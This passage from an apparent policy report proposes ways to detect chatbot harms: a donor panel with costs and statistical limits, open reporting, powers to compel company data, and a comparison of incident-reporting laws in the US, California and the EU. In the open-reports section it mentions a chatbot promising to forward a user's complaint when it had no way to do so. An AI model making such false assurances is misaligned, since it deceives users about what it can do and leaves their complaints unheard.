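| Reading flagged conversations | 300,000 at one minute each, $40 an hour | $200,000 |
| Automated analysis | 30 million conversations | $15,000 |
| Total | | About $6.6 million |

If 68 per cent of members left every six months, as in the German study of social media donors, replacing them would cost another $1.6 million a year in invitations alone. For comparison, the US AI Safety Institute had a budget of $10 million in 2024.

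A panel this size would still be too small for many questions. A group that makes up 10 per cent of users would have 2,500 members and perhaps two or three cases a year. A chatbot that only 5 per cent of members use would have about one case a year. The panel could therefore compare the most popular services but not the small ones. If a harm affected 1 user in 10,000, the panel would have an 8 per cent chance of seeing no cases in a year.

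#### Open reports

An open reporting channel would cover some of what the panel misses. Anyone could use it, including relatives, patients and rejected job applicants. The body would apply sequential tests to the reports, of the kind developed for aggregated individual reporting. The channel would have to run outside the chatbot because, as Brooks found, a chatbot can promise to pass on a complaint when it has no way to do so.

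Reports and the panel could support each other. If several people reported that a chatbot had told them to skip epilepsy medicine, researchers could search the panel's chat histories for similar advice and add a question to the next survey. The panel would probably have too few people with epilepsy, in which case the body would need the chatbot company's data.

#### The power to get company data

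After an alarm, the body should have a right to specific facts, such as how many people used each version and when the company switched versions. It could also require the company to run a classifier for the suspected harm on a large random sample of conversations and hand over the counts. If the company had first released an update to a random half of its users, comparing the two halves would show whether the update had made the harm more common.

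The panel would make it harder for a company to give misleading answers. Members could let the company run the same classifier on their accounts, and the body could compare the company's counts with its own. If the company found 10 cases among members whose donated histories contained 30, the body would know that something was wrong.

Some regulators already receive this kind of data. Stein and Dunlop note that the UK's Office for National Statistics continuously receives anonymised payment data from credit card companies. In the US, several states have issued subpoenas seeking information about ChatGPT users' safety, according to ABC News' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm as IPO looms* (2026). But subpoenas usually come after a problem has become serious, and they don't produce standard figures for comparing companies.

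Stein and Dunlop warn that political freedom suffers when governments scan people's chats, so the body should ask for counts first, read conversations only when counts aren't enough, and be separate from the police. OpenAI said it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). People who feared such a referral might keep their most troubling chats out of the panel, which would bias its results.

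### Government reporting systems and the right to complain

No government runs this combination, but some have parts of it. Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025) argues for a government system to collect reports of AI failures from developers and users, because companies hold most of the information about how their models perform after release. It says the system could start small and wouldn't need a large new agency.

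*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, surveys existing US systems for reporting problems with drugs, vaccines, aircraft and computer security, and proposes a fuller version for AI. Developers would have to report a short list of severe events, and users could voluntarily report less serious ones. Reports would go to existing agencies where possible, so a failure in an AI medical device would be reported to the drug and device regulator. The paper also stresses incentives to report, such as the protection from some penalties that pilots get when they report safety problems to a system run by NASA.

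Starting with severe, clearly defined events would keep the workload manageable and suit incidents like the Hugging Face break-in. It would do less for diffuse harms, because a developer can't report an event that neither it nor the user has recognised, and a small difference in error rates between groups may involve no event. The voluntary reports would be more useful for detecting these harms, but only if the agency had the staff to analyse them together.

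When Gailmard and colleagues wrote in 2025, Congress had considered bills with reporting requirements but had not passed one. The White House's AI Action Plan that July called for better responses to AI incidents, with an emphasis on cybersecurity. California has gone further with its Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, which requires large developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state and lets members of the public report them too. The definition covers events such as deaths or injuries from loss of control of a model, so a chatbot's bad medical advice would normally fall outside it.

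Article 85 of the EU's AI Act gives people a broader right. Any person or organisation with grounds to believe that someone has broken the Act can complain to the national authority that enforces it. The complainant doesn't have to be a victim, so a charity could submit evidence pooled from thousands of people. The article has applied since 2 August 2026.

| | Who reports | What they can report | Status |
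|---|---|---|---|
| Gailmard and colleagues' proposal | Developers must, others may | Severe events at first, with lesser harms reported voluntarily | Proposal |
| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | Large developers must, the public may | Critical safety incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| Article 85 of the EU AI Act | Any person or organisation | Suspected breaches of the Act | Applied since August 2026 |

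Article 85 has important gaps. A chatbot can give harmful advice without its developer breaking the Act, in which case users have no grounds for a complaint. Authorities must take complaints into account in their monitoring, but the article sets no deadline for a reply and doesn't require them to look for patterns across complaints. The European Commission, not the national authorities, supervises the duties that apply to general-purpose models themselves. Article 89 lets companies that build products on those models complain to the Commission about the models' developers, but gives ordinary users no such right.

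The Act separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious damage to health and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Discrimination by a hiring tool could be such a breach. But if each rejected applicant sees only their own letter, the incident may go unnoticed until someone compares the letters. Without any change to the law, national authorities could make Article 85 much more useful for such cases by asking every complainant which system and version was involved and testing the complaints together.
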